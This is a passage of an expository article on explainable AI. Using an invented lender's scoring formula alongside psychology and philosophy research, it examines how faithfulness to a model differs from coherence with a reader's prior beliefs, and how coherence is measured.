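# Coherence of AI explanations with prior knowledge: when a faithful explanation is hard to accept

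## Faithful to the model, or in line with what the reader believes

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to tell people why an AI system produced a particular output. A modern model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. Nobody writes down reasons during training, so a doctor, a loan applicant or an auditor who wants to know the reason for an answer needs something besides the model itself.

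Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour "in human-understandable terms". Because this definition involves both a model and a person, an explanation can describe the model accurately but seem absurd to its reader, or sound right but misdescribe the model.

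### An invented lender

Suppose a lender scores applicants on three yes-or-no facts: a steady job (J), an earlier loan (L) and savings above 10,000 (S).

score = 1.0 × J + 2.0 × L − 1.5 × S

The lender approves anyone who scores 1.0 or more. An applicant with a steady job, no earlier loan and large savings has J = 1, L = 0 and S = 1, which gives 1.0 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the lender refuses. (The minus sign on savings is meant to look odd.)

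An explanation of this refusal could take several forms:

- A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution: job +1.0, earlier loan 0, savings −1.5.
- A rule states conditions that lead to the outcome: the lender refuses anyone who has no earlier loan and savings above 10,000. For this model the rule holds with or without a steady job.
- A counterfactual names a change that would have reversed the outcome: with savings of 10,000 or less, you would have got the loan.
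- A written reason puts the matter in ordinary language: we refused because your savings are high.

Nauta and colleagues sorted explanations into fourteen categories by format and found that feature attribution was the most common. They did not give counterfactuals a separate category, because counterfactuals answer a different question but are still presented as text, rules or another existing format.

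Anyone can read the reasons for an output directly from a formula with three terms. For a model with millions of terms, developers usually turn to a post hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced a well-known procedure called LIME. LIME explains a single prediction of any classifier by fitting a simple model that approximates the classifier's behaviour near that input. The reader sees the simple model instead of the classifier and has to hope that the two match.

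### Faithfulness and coherence

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed or how it behaves. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that this definition is incomplete, because no one can check an explanation's accuracy before settling what it asserts. For example, "your savings are high" is true if it means that the refusal depended on the savings, since the same applicant with S = 0 scores 1.0 and gets the loan. But it is false if it means that high savings were enough on their own to cause a refusal, since an applicant with the same savings, a steady job and an earlier loan scores 1.5 and also gets the loan.

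Researchers test these two readings separately. The comprehensiveness test removes the inputs named in an explanation and measures how far the model's score drops. The sufficiency test keeps only those inputs and measures how much of the score remains. Shanklin and colleagues show that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For the lender, a reason will count as faithful if changing that one fact would have changed the decision.

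Coherence is how well an explanation fits the reader's prior knowledge, which here means anything the reader already believed about the subject, true or false. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) call this property "alignment" in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*. In their example of a model that detects dogs in photographs, an explanation that highlights the dog is aligned, and one that highlights the background is not.

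Many papers use the word "plausibility" instead, but its meaning varies. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses it for how convincing an explanation is to people, while *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for the appearance of coherence and logical consistency. A fluent paragraph can have that appearance and still contradict what its reader knows about loans, so "coherence" here means only fit with prior knowledge. Coherence therefore also depends on the reader. A credit analyst who has seen many well-off people default might find the savings reason natural.

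Intelligibility is a lower bar, requiring only that the reader can follow the explanation. "Your savings are high" is intelligible, and it annoys partly because the reader understands it. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) notes that people may understand an explanation and still find it implausible, particularly when it challenges what they believed. Acceptability is the reader's willingness to believe the explanation or act on it. Coherence should help, but other things matter too. An applicant might accept the savings reason after seeing the formula, or reject an ordinary reason out of distrust of banks.

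Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) discuss this problem in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* for linear models, the simple family to which the lender's formula belongs. The weights describe such a model fully, but a non-expert will not necessarily find them plausible. Rizzo and colleagues also split every explanation into evidence, such as the weights, and a person's interpretation of it, such as "a bigger weight means a bigger contribution". The interpretation can be wrong even when the evidence is genuine. They give the example of attention weights, which are numbers inside many language models. Researchers commonly read these as showing how much each word mattered to the output, but later tests undermined that reading.

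### Four answers to one applicant

Suppose the refused applicant believes that savings make a borrower safer and that lenders prefer people with a borrowing record and care about income. A reply may or may not be faithful to the model, and may or may not fit these beliefs, so four possible replies cover every combination.

| Reason given | Faithful? | Coherent? | Check against the model |
|---|---|---|---|
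| "Your savings are high" | Yes | No | With S = 0 the score is 1.0: approved |
| "You have had no earlier loan" | Yes | Yes | With L = 1 the score is 1.5: approved |
| "Your income is low" | No | Yes | The formula has no term for income |
| "Your surname" | No | No | The formula has no term for surnames |

Faithfulness also comes in degrees, and the example is small enough to measure them. Han and colleagues use an "F-score", which is the share of cases near the explained one in which a simple stand-in gives the same or nearly the same output as the model. We can turn each reply into a crude stand-in, such as "refuse if savings are high, otherwise approve", and run it on all eight possible applicants. The savings rule matches the lender's decision in six of the eight cases, and so does the rule about earlier loans. A rule about income or surnames, if those vary independently of the three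 facts, matches half the time, which is no better than chance. By this measure, the reply that the applicant finds ridiculous is exactly as faithful to the model as the one the applicant would accept.

Han and colleagues ran an experiment with the same four combinations to find out which of the two properties people's trust depends on. They highlighted sensible or irrelevant regions of butterfly photographs and chest x-rays by hand, and chose very high or very low F-scores to go with them.

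Hand-made cases show only that the combinations are possible. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) provides evidence from trained models. It gave image classifiers a misleading shortcut, then tried several training methods meant to steer them off it. One method made the models rely more on the foreground and hold up better when the shortcut changed, but it could lower the measured faithfulness of their explanations. Two other methods improved plausibility more consistently than faithfulness. The study also warns that a more faithful explanation only gives a better picture of the model's current decision process, which may still rest on the wrong evidence.

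### Where the distinction came from

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes "descriptive" from "persuasive" explanations. A descriptive explanation matches the model as closely as its format allows. A persuasive one matches it less closely in order to suit the reader's preferences, knowledge or patience. By this definition, even cutting a decision tree from forty levels to ten so that a person can follow it counts as persuasion.

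People understand and trust models more readily when the models match their expectations. Herman worried that researchers who pick explanation methods by how well people respond to them will at some point reward explanations for matching the reader's mistaken beliefs, even as the explanations become less faithful to the model. Publication makes the problem worse, because the methods that score well get into print and other researchers copy them.

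One of Herman's remedies was to build the faithful explanation first and adapt it to the reader in a separate step. The other was to write the reader's beliefs openly into the quantity that the explanation method minimises, by adding a penalty:

$$C_{user} \sum_i \left(y_{user}(x_i) - \hat{y}_{expl}(x_i)\right)^2$$

For each case $x_i$, the penalty grows with the gap between the output the reader expects and the output the explanation predicts. The weight $C_{user}$ runs from 0 to 1 and represents how much the reader trusts their own judgement over the explanation. At 0, the reader's beliefs have no effect. At higher values, an applicant's belief that savers get loans shifts the explanation away from the savings term, but anyone can at least see how strong that influence is. Herman conceded that collecting what a given reader knows takes a lot of work and is never complete.

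Jacovi and Goldberg credited Herman and described the distinction in the terms most researchers now use, faithfulness and plausibility. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it.

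Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Nor, they argued, is an explanation shown to be faithful because it helps people make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not show which words the model had used.

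Researchers were slow to accept this point. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method and found that one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. This was typically a few examples that looked reasonable, which is a judgment about their coherence with prior knowledge.

### Three questions that get mixed up

Much of the confusion goes away if we ask separately whether the prediction is right, whether the explanation accurately describes the model, and whether it accurately describes the world.

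If the refused applicant would have repaid, the refusal was a mistake, but "your savings are high" still accurately explains why the lender made it. The formula cannot show whether people with large savings actually miss more payments. Likewise, low income might predict default nationwide without affecting this lender's decision.

Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by judging how reasonable it looks. Nauta and colleagues point out that an explanation can look unreasonable because of a fault in either the model or the explanation method. A reasonable-looking explanation can also mislead. They cite work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. Some of these maps look very much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using the classifier at all. A viewer who sees the outline of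 a bird in such a map may conclude that the model recognised the bird by its shape.

The distinction between model and world also arises in the mathematics of feature attribution. Many methods use Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a total among players by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join. Applying them to a model requires deciding what it means to know some inputs and not others. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two answers. The "observational" version fills in the unknown inputs with values that usually accompany the known ones. The "interventional" version fixes the known inputs and ignores their correlations with the unknown ones.

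Suppose that people with low incomes have seldom had an earlier loan. The observational version can then attribute part of a refusal to income, even though the formula never uses it, because knowing someone's income changes the score one would expect. The interventional version attributes nothing to income. Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and a different version suited each of their two test cases, credit risk and biological discovery. A biologist may well want to learn about the data, but the refused applicant is asking what the lender's formula did, and "your income is low" is still a false answer to that question.

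### One refusal, several true reasons

The applicant already has two faithful reasons to choose from, and which one is *the* reason depends on the comparison. Compared with an approved applicant who differs only in having small savings, our applicant is 1.5 points short, all because of savings. Compared with one who differs only in having had a loan, our applicant is 2.0 points short, all because of the missing loan. Compared with someone who differs in both, the gap is 3.5 points, 2.0 from the loan and 1.5 from the savings. The attribution given earlier in effect compared the applicant with someone who had no job, no loan and no savings, so the missing loan counted for nothing. All four attributions are correct. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) makes the same observation about attribution in general. Although a theorem seems to single out one answer, there are many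 Shapley values, which differ in how they refer to the model, the training data and the context of the explanation.

Real lenders face this choice in every refusal letter. US law requires creditors to give the principal reasons when they turn someone down, and Shanklin and colleagues report that this duty survived the changes regulators made to the surrounding rules in 2025 and 2026. They argue for comparing the applicant with someone just above the passing score, because the letter is supposed to show where the application fell short. That advice is of limited help for our applicant, because the reason is savings when the comparison is with an approved applicant at 1.0 and the missing loan when it is with one at 1.5.

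The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator in charge, puts faithfulness ahead of coherence in its official commentary. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and bars the creditor from leaving out a factor that was a principal reason. This applies even when the applicant may not see how a factor, such as the age of a car, relates to creditworthiness. But the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Similarly, our lender could write "savings", and the applicant would almost certainly assume that their savings were too low.

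## How people weigh an explanation against what they already believe

An applicant who reads "savings" in a refusal letter and assumes theirs were too low fills a gap in the explanation with a prior belief. Philosophers and psychologists studied this habit long before anyone had to explain a computer model. They asked when a new explanation replaces an old belief, and whether people who keep the old belief are making a mistake.

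### Thagard's seven principles

The philosopher Paul Thagard published a theory of explanatory coherence in 1989 and revised it in 1992. His main examples came from the history of science, such as Lavoisier's argument for oxygen over phlogiston. In this theory, coherence is a relation between any two propositions, which either hold together or resist holding together ("incohere"). Fit with prior knowledge is the special case in which the reader already believes one of the propositions.

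Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, sets out the revised list:

1. Symmetry: if P coheres with Q, then Q coheres with P, and the same goes for incoherence.
2. Explanation: a hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains, and hypotheses that explain something together cohere with each other. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker each of these ties becomes.
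3. Analogy: if two similar hypotheses explain two similar facts, the hypotheses cohere with each other, and so do the facts.
4. Data priority: a report of an observation has some acceptability of its own, though people can still reject it.
5. Contradiction: propositions that contradict each other incohere.
6. Competition: two hypotheses that explain the same fact incohere, unless one helps to explain the other or they explain something together.
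7. Acceptability: how acceptable a proposition is depends on its coherence with all the others. A hypothesis also loses acceptability if it explains only a few of the relevant observations and nothing explains the rest.

Thagard's 1989 list of principles did not include competition. He added it later for cases like the extinction of the dinosaurs, where a meteorite and a fall in sea level could both have contributed but scientists treat them as rival explanations. He also dropped a principle from the 1989 list about the coherence of whole systems, because it did little to clarify actual cases.

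None of the principles makes a belief more acceptable just because it is older. According to this theory, an old belief is hard to give up only because it explains many things or because other accepted beliefs explain it.

### A network small enough to run by hand

Thagard wrote a computer program, ECHO, that applies the principles. Each proposition becomes a unit with an activation between −1 (fully rejected) and 1 (fully accepted). Coherent propositions get an excitatory link, with a positive weight, and incoherent ones get an inhibitory link, with a negative weight. A special evidence unit, fixed at 1, feeds the units that stand for observations. All other units start at 0 and change together in repeated cycles:

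$$a_j(t+1) = a_j(t)(1-\theta) + \begin{cases} net_j\,(1 - a_j(t)) & \text{if } net_j > 0 \\ net_j\,(a_j(t) + 1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, and $net_j$ is the sum of its neighbours' activations, each multiplied by the weight of the link. The decay $\theta$ pulls every unit back towards 0. Thagard's default values are 0.04 for excitatory links, −0.06 for inhibitory links and 0.05 for decay. He chose them because they made his networks settle quickly; he did not fit them to human judgements.

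In the example of the refused applicant, the old belief is that the lender counts large savings in an applicant's favour. This belief explains two facts: a friend with large savings got a loan, and the lender's website advises people to save before applying. The new explanation, that the lender counts large savings against applicants, contradicts the old belief and explains one fact, the refusal.

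In the first cycle, each of the three facts rises to 0.04 and the two hypotheses stay at 0. In the second cycle, the old belief receives 0.04 × 0.04 from each of its two facts and rises to 0.0032, while the new explanation, with one fact, rises to 0.0016. Both keep rising for a while, but the old belief rises faster and eventually inhibits the new explanation more than its single fact supports it.

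A unit with positive input stops changing when its activation equals $net/(net + \theta)$, where $net$ is its input. The old belief's two facts settle at 0.553 and the new explanation at −0.264, so the old belief's input is 2 × 0.04 × 0.553 + 0.06 × 0.264, or about 0.060. The second term is positive because the new explanation's activation and its link to the old belief are both negative, so rejecting the new explanation increases the old belief's input. The old belief's activation therefore settles at 0.060/0.110, or about 0.55.

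The applicant might then learn more facts that only the new explanation accounts for, such as that a colleague who also had large savings was refused. The old belief still explains two facts in every row below.

| Facts the new explanation accounts for | Old belief | New explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2, plus a reason for the lender's policy | 0.18 | 0.46 |
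| 3 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 4 | −0.12 | 0.66 |

With three facts, the new explanation ends with a higher value than the old belief, but the old belief falls below zero only with four. The final values are the same when the old belief starts at 1 and the new explanation at −1.

The middle row adds a hypothesis, for example that wealthy customers repay early and so pay the lender less interest. No observation directly supports this hypothesis, but it breaks the tie because it explains the lender's policy and so coheres with it. An applicant whose refusal letter lists only "savings" lacks this kind of support.

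### The Bayesian account

Many philosophers and AI researchers prefer to describe acceptance with probabilities. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{P(E)}$$

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. For two rival hypotheses, the odds after seeing the evidence are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of their P(E | H) values.

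Suppose the applicant starts out thinking there is a 5% chance (odds of 1 to 19) that this lender counts savings against people. Suppose also that each new fact is three times as likely if the lender does this as if it doesn't, and that the facts are otherwise independent. One fact raises the odds to 3 to 19, or a 14% chance. Two facts raise the chance to 32%, and three raise it to 59%. Someone who started at 50% would reach 75% after one fact. So two people can interpret the same evidence correctly and still disagree about the explanation.

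In both accounts, a well-supported belief resists a new explanation, but enough evidence overturns it. Bayes' theorem takes the old belief's weight as a number set at the outset, whereas ECHO derives the weight from a list of what the belief explains and what explains the belief. To represent the fact that burglaries are more common than earthquakes, Thagard added the burglary rate as another hypothesis that explains the burglary.

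The accounts also treat added detail differently. Under probability theory, "the lender counts savings against people because they repay early" cannot be more probable than "the lender counts savings against people", since the longer claim includes the shorter one. In ECHO, hypotheses that work together raise each other's activation, so adding the reason can make the policy easier to accept. A probabilist can still say that hearing a good reason made the policy seem more likely, but then the applicant has revised the prior, and Bayes' theorem does not determine by how much.

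Activations are not probabilities either. In the tied row of the table, two contradictory claims both have positive activation, which counts as accepting each to some degree. The probabilities of two contradictory claims can never add up to more than 1.

Thagard's main complaint about the probabilistic approach was that it was impractical. His network for the dispute between Copernicus and Ptolemy has 143 propositions. He estimated that a probabilistic version would need 45,348 conditional probabilities, only 469 of which could come directly from the links in ECHO. He concluded that probabilism "reigns supreme as the epistemology of Eternal Beings" and that everyone else needs a less demanding method. He also guessed that his approach would suit social reasoning best and games of chance worst, and admitted that the psychological experiments had not yet been done.

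*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of the social sciences, found that the most likely explanation is not always the best one for a person, and that people find statistical generalisations unsatisfying unless they come with a cause. On that evidence, telling the applicant only that 80% of similar people were refused would not satisfy them, even if the figure were accurate.

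### Tests on people

In *Explanatory Coherence and Belief Revision in Naïve Physics*, Ranney and Thagard (1988) studied how people change their everyday beliefs about motion as they learn elementary physics. They turned what individual learners said into propositions and explanatory links, then ran ECHO on them. They report that the simulations reproduced the changes in belief and some of their timing.

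This is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers built each network after they knew what the learner had said. They had to decide which statements became units and which explained which, and those decisions can largely determine the result. Ranney and Schank (1995), in *Protocol Modeling, Bifurcation/Bootstrapping, And Convince Me*, describe a later, harder test in which ECHO predicted in advance how believable people would find the statements in a text. *Assessing Explanatory Coherence* (1992) reports a problem with this method. A network built from the text alone did not fully capture how people understood it, and knowledge from outside the text probably biased them towards some of the hypotheses. Predicting whether a reader will accept an explanation therefore requires finding out what that reader already believes.

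Read and Marcus-Newhall (1993), in *Explanatory Coherence in Social Explanations*, tested several principles of Thagard's theory separately, using short stories about people. In one story, a woman is tired, nauseous and gaining weight. Each symptom could have its own cause, or she could be pregnant. People preferred the pregnancy, as the theory predicts, because it explains more with fewer assumptions. The results also supported the idea that an explanation is more convincing when something else explains it, and less convincing when a good alternative is available.

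But a Bayesian account can also predict the preference for pregnancy. If each of the four conditions had a 5% chance and they were independent, pregnancy would be 400 times as likely as the other three together. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation*, separated simplicity from probability by telling participants how common the causes were. They responded to the frequencies, but needed disproportionately strong evidence to choose a complex explanation over a simple one. She interpreted this as a higher prior for simple explanations. On that interpretation, people still follow Bayes' rule, but their prior includes a preference that Thagard had stated as a principle.

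### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

In all these studies, people could reasonably draw on their beliefs about the world. But in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked participants to judge only whether a conclusion followed necessarily from two premises, so whether the conclusion was true was irrelevant.

For example, suppose that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which hardly anyone believes. It may also seem to follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes. That is true in reality, but the premises do not prove it, because every addictive thing could still be an expensive cigarette.

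The experiments crossed validity with believability. Averaged over three experiments, participants accepted the conclusions at these rates:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

People accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones, whether or not the conclusion was believable. But they accepted invalid arguments for believable conclusions more often than valid arguments for unbelievable ones. Believability raised acceptance by 61 percentage points when the argument was invalid and by 33 when it was valid.

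Psychologists have argued about this last pattern ever since. Evans and his colleagues considered the possibility that people accept believable conclusions without much checking and examine the logic only when they dislike the conclusion. This explains why validity mattered so much more in the right-hand column, but people cannot have skipped the logic completely in the left-hand one, where validity still made a difference of 18 points. Another possibility was that people fall back on belief when the premises allow a conclusion but do not prove it. Oakhill, Johnson-Laird and Garnham later proposed that people first imagine one situation that fits the premises, and look for others mainly when the conclusion seems false. All of these accounts attribute the effect to the reasoning itself.

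Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect With ROCs*, argued that the belief bias effect is a response bias. Suppose people call an argument "valid" when it feels strong enough to pass a threshold. Believable conclusions might lower that threshold without changing how well people can tell good arguments from bad ones.

The four percentages are compatible with this. Suppose the strength of invalid arguments follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the strength of valid arguments follows one with mean 1.54 and standard deviation 1.71. A threshold of −0.55 for believable conclusions and 1.28 for unbelievable ones then gives all four percentages. This proves very little, because the calculation uses four adjustable numbers to match four percentages. Dube and his colleagues therefore also asked people how confident they were, which shows what happens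 at several thresholds instead of one. They found that believability moved the threshold and left accuracy about the same.

Klauer and Kellen (2011) disputed the analysis. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2013) then found that believability could affect accuracy after all, depending on the complexity of the argument, the time available and the reasoner's cognitive ability. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) returned to the response-bias explanation with a more elaborate model. None of these researchers doubts that people accept believable conclusions more readily than unbelievable ones.

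The dispute affects how to help people judge explanations. If belief changes their reasoning, it might help to have them examine an explanation that fits their beliefs as hard as one that doesn't. If belief only moves their threshold for accepting an explanation, they can already tell good explanations from bad as well as they ever will, and the remedy is to get them to apply the same threshold whether or not an explanation fits their beliefs.

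### Comparing the AI's explanation with one's own

These experiments used arguments and stories. Readers of AI explanations also have to form an idea of the system that produced the output, and they often base it on themselves. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) write that people may interpret an AI's behaviour by imagining what they would have done in its place. They cite evidence that even computer science students attribute human-like thinking to AI systems, though less so when the explanation gives no justification for the decision.

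Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned this idea into a model that makes numerical predictions. It covers explanations of image classifiers that take the form of saliency maps. The model assumes that without an explanation, people expect the AI to make the same decision as they would. When they see a map, they compare it with the map they would have given themselves for each possible answer. In simplified notation:

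$$P(c \mid e, x) \propto P(c \mid x)\; \exp(-\lambda\, d(e, e_c))$$

P(c | x) is how strongly the reader expects, before seeing any explanation, that the AI will put image x in class c. d(e, e_c) is the distance between the AI's map e and the reader's own map e_c for that class, and λ sets how quickly similarity falls as that distance grows. The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed the exponential as a general law of how people and animals extend what they have learned to new cases.

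Suppose a photograph shows a husky in the snow, and the reader gives an 80% chance that the AI calls it a husky and a 20% chance that it calls it a wolf. The map highlights the snow. If λ is 1 and the distance from this map to the reader's map is 3 for "husky" and 1 for "wolf", the two products are 0.040 and 0.074. The reader now gives a 65% chance that the AI said "wolf".

Yang and his colleagues tested the theory in a preregistered study, in which people saw images with saliency maps and predicted the AI's classification. The theory's predictions quantitatively matched the participants' predictions. So people took a map that clashed with what they would have highlighted as a sign that the AI had given a different answer from theirs.

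The study measured what people think the AI decided, while other experiments measured whether people trust it. The model also implies that people can misread a faithful map. Someone who highlights the snow in their own map for "husky" would take the same highlight as a sign that the AI agreed with them. But if the AI did call the animal a husky because of the snow, a reader whose own map leaves out the snow would guess its answer wrongly.

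### Is it a mistake to rely on prior belief?

On the Bayesian account, people should weigh an explanation against what they already believe, because someone who ignored their prior would believe every explanation that fit the latest fact. Philosophers of science often count fit with existing knowledge as a merit in a theory, and Zukerman (2024), in *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues*, traces versions of this idea from Hempel and Oppenheim in 1948 to the present. Zukerman adopts a version that requires fit with *warranted* beliefs, which is stricter than fit with whatever the reader happens to think. Quine and Ullian asked only that a hypothesis conflict with as few previous beliefs as possible.

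A set of false beliefs can still be coherent. Thagard (2006), in *Coherence, Truth, and the Development of Scientific Knowledge*, rejects the view that coherence always leads to truth. He argues that the right kind of coherence, in which explanations describe mechanisms, leads at least to approximate truth. The applicant's belief that savers make good borrowers could meet that standard if it is based on knowledge of how people repay loans, but it may fit the applicant's other beliefs just as well if it is based on a bank's advertising.

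Participants in the belief-bias experiments were asked whether arguments were valid, so they made an error when they called a valid argument invalid because they disbelieved its conclusion. They were not wrong to doubt the conclusion itself. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so someone who knows that cigarettes are addictive is right not to be persuaded by a valid argument that implies otherwise.

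The refused applicant can make the same kind of error by treating a fact about borrowers as proof of how the lender's formula works. Knowing that savers usually repay their loans is a good reason to doubt that savings make people risky. It is also some evidence about the formula, because lenders generally try to predict repayment, but that evidence is weaker if the lender predicts repayment badly. The applicant can also make the mistake of using the same belief twice. An applicant who starts at odds of 1 to 19 has already allowed for what they know about lending, and should not then dismiss each new fact because it conflicts with that knowledge.

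Whoever writes the explanation can partly remedy this. Zukerman notes that an explanation can describe how a model's output contradicts accepted knowledge and still be consistent with that knowledge. For example, an applicant can accept the explanation "Our formula counts large savings against you, although most people would expect the opposite" without changing their mind about savers.

Readers can also test their understanding of an explanation against what the AI does next. Jacovi and colleagues call an explanation successful if the AI's later behaviour does not contradict the reader's resulting picture of it. They also call this "coherence", but they mean consistency with the system's later behaviour, not with the reader's prior beliefs. They treat a contradiction as a reason to revise the picture, not as a failure. For example, a rejected applicant who took the explanation "savings"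 to mean that their savings were too low would save more and expect approval. A second refusal would give them a reason to reconsider that interpretation.

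## Measuring agreement with human knowledge, and what it does not show

An applicant who is refused a loan can check one explanation against the lender's next decision. Researchers who develop explanation methods have to compare thousands of explanations, and many do this by scoring how closely each one matches what people already believe.

### One property among twelve

Nauta and colleagues split the quality of an explanation into twelve properties and sorted them into three groups.

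| Group | Property | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | How faithful the explanation is to the model |
| | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers |
| | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
| | Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| | Contrastivity | How well it separates this outcome from others |
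| | Covariate complexity | How complicated its features are |
| Presentation | Compactness | Its size |
| | Composition | Its format and organisation |
| | Confidence | Whether it includes accurate probabilities |
| User | Context | How relevant it is to the user's needs |
| | Coherence | How well it fits prior knowledge and beliefs |
| | Controllability | How far the user can interact with it |

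Their full definition of coherence is agreement with "relevant background knowledge, beliefs and general consensus". These can conflict, since most people may believe something about loans that lenders know to be false. The definition leaves out internal coherence, which is whether the parts of an explanation fit each other.

Coherence was one of the two properties researchers measured most often. Among papers that introduced an explanation method and tested it quantitatively, 73 measured only one property, often coherence.

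*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that proposed ways to evaluate explanations, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. It uses seven properties instead of twelve, and includes coherence under "plausibility". Other frameworks had called much the same thing "localization", because they checked where in an image an explanation pointed, or "comprehensibility", meaning similarity to the reasons an expert would choose.

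The merged category is broader than coherence because it also includes the expectation that explanations of different inputs should differ. A method could meet that expectation by highlighting something different but meaningless for each input.

### Scoring a single explanation

Most coherence scores compare an explanation with a human rationale, the part of the input that people mark as the reason for a label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) invented a useful example in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, a film review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short."

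Suppose a classifier scores how negative a review is. It adds 0.5 if the review contains "Iran", 0.3 for "disappointed" and 0.2 for "short", and it calls the review negative if the total reaches 0.5. It might have learned the weight on "Iran" from training reviews in which the films about Iran happened to be bad. A review containing all three words scores 1.0, and a faithful explanation highlights those three words. The people who labelled the review marked five words, "disappointed that it's so short".

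Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of words that both the highlight H and the human rationale R contain by the number that at least one of them contains:

$$IoU = \frac{|H \cap R|}{|H \cup R|} = \frac{2}{6} \approx 0.33$$

Token F1 combines precision, the share of highlighted words that people also marked (2 of 3), with recall, the share of the people's words that the explanation highlighted (2 of 5):

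$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times precision \times recall}{precision + recall} = \frac{2\,|H \cap R|}{|H| + |R|} = \frac{4}{8} = 0.50$$

For a single explanation, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so both measures rank any two highlights in the same order of closeness to a given rationale. For images, the same formulas apply to pixels instead of words.

The pointing game is simpler and counts an explanation as a hit whenever its highest-ranked word or pixel falls inside the region that people marked. The score for a dataset is the share of hits. The top word here is "Iran", so this explanation is a miss.

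Location means little in a table of facts about a loan applicant, but experts often know which way each fact should count. Sign agreement is the share of these expectations that the explanation meets:

$$agreement = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{j \in E} \mathbf{1}\left[\,sign(a_j) = s_j\,\right]$$

$E$ is the set of features the expert has expectations about, $a_j$ is the weight the explanation gives feature $j$, and $s_j$ is the sign the expert expects. The bracket counts 1 if the signs match and 0 if they don't. The weights in the lender's formula were +1.0 for a job, +2.0 for an earlier loan and −1.5 for savings. Someone who expects all three to help an applicant would score these weights 2/3. A credit analyst who expects savings to count against an applicant would score them 1.

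A published coherence score measures how well an explanation matches the beliefs of whoever made the reference, who may have little in common with the eventual reader. For written explanations, researchers often count the words and phrases shared with a reference text. Nauta and colleagues note that these counts also vary with how fluent people find the text, so they mix coherence with style.

When nobody has annotated the data, some researchers compare an explanation with the output of another explanation method that they already trust. Dembinsky and colleagues call this "mutual coherence" and cite earlier critics who warned that two methods can share the same bias. Human knowledge enters this comparison only through the choice of which method to trust.

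### The same formula can measure faithfulness

Comparison with a reference is the most common approach in the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, with 119 publications. In 69 of them people supplied the reference, and in the other 50 the researchers built artificial data in which they knew what determined the label. The IoU formula is the same for both kinds of reference. One artificial dataset contains pictures of flowers whose classes differ only in the colour of one area. A model that classifies these flowers almost perfectly has presumably learned to use that area, so an explanation's overlap with it is some evidence of how faithful the explanation is.

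Artificial data works this way only if the intended feature is the only one that predicts the label, and the review found that this was not always the case.

ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues released in 2019, measures both properties on real text. In its seven English-language datasets, one of which contains film reviews, people marked the words that justify each answer. ERASER scores coherence with token F1 and with a stricter use of IoU, which counts a highlighted span as a match only if its IoU with a human span is above 0.5. The three highlighted words in our review are separate spans with IoUs of at most 1/5, so the explanation scores 0 on this stricter measure and 0.50 on token F1.

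For faithfulness, ERASER uses the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests:

$$comprehensiveness = m(x) - m(x \setminus H) \qquad sufficiency = m(x) - m(H)$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's score for its answer on the full text, $m(x \setminus H)$ is its score without the highlighted words, and $m(H)$ is its score on those words alone. A faithful highlight should have a large comprehensiveness value and a sufficiency value near zero. The table compares the faithful highlight with one that copies the human rationale.

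| | Iran, disappointed, short | disappointed that it's so short |
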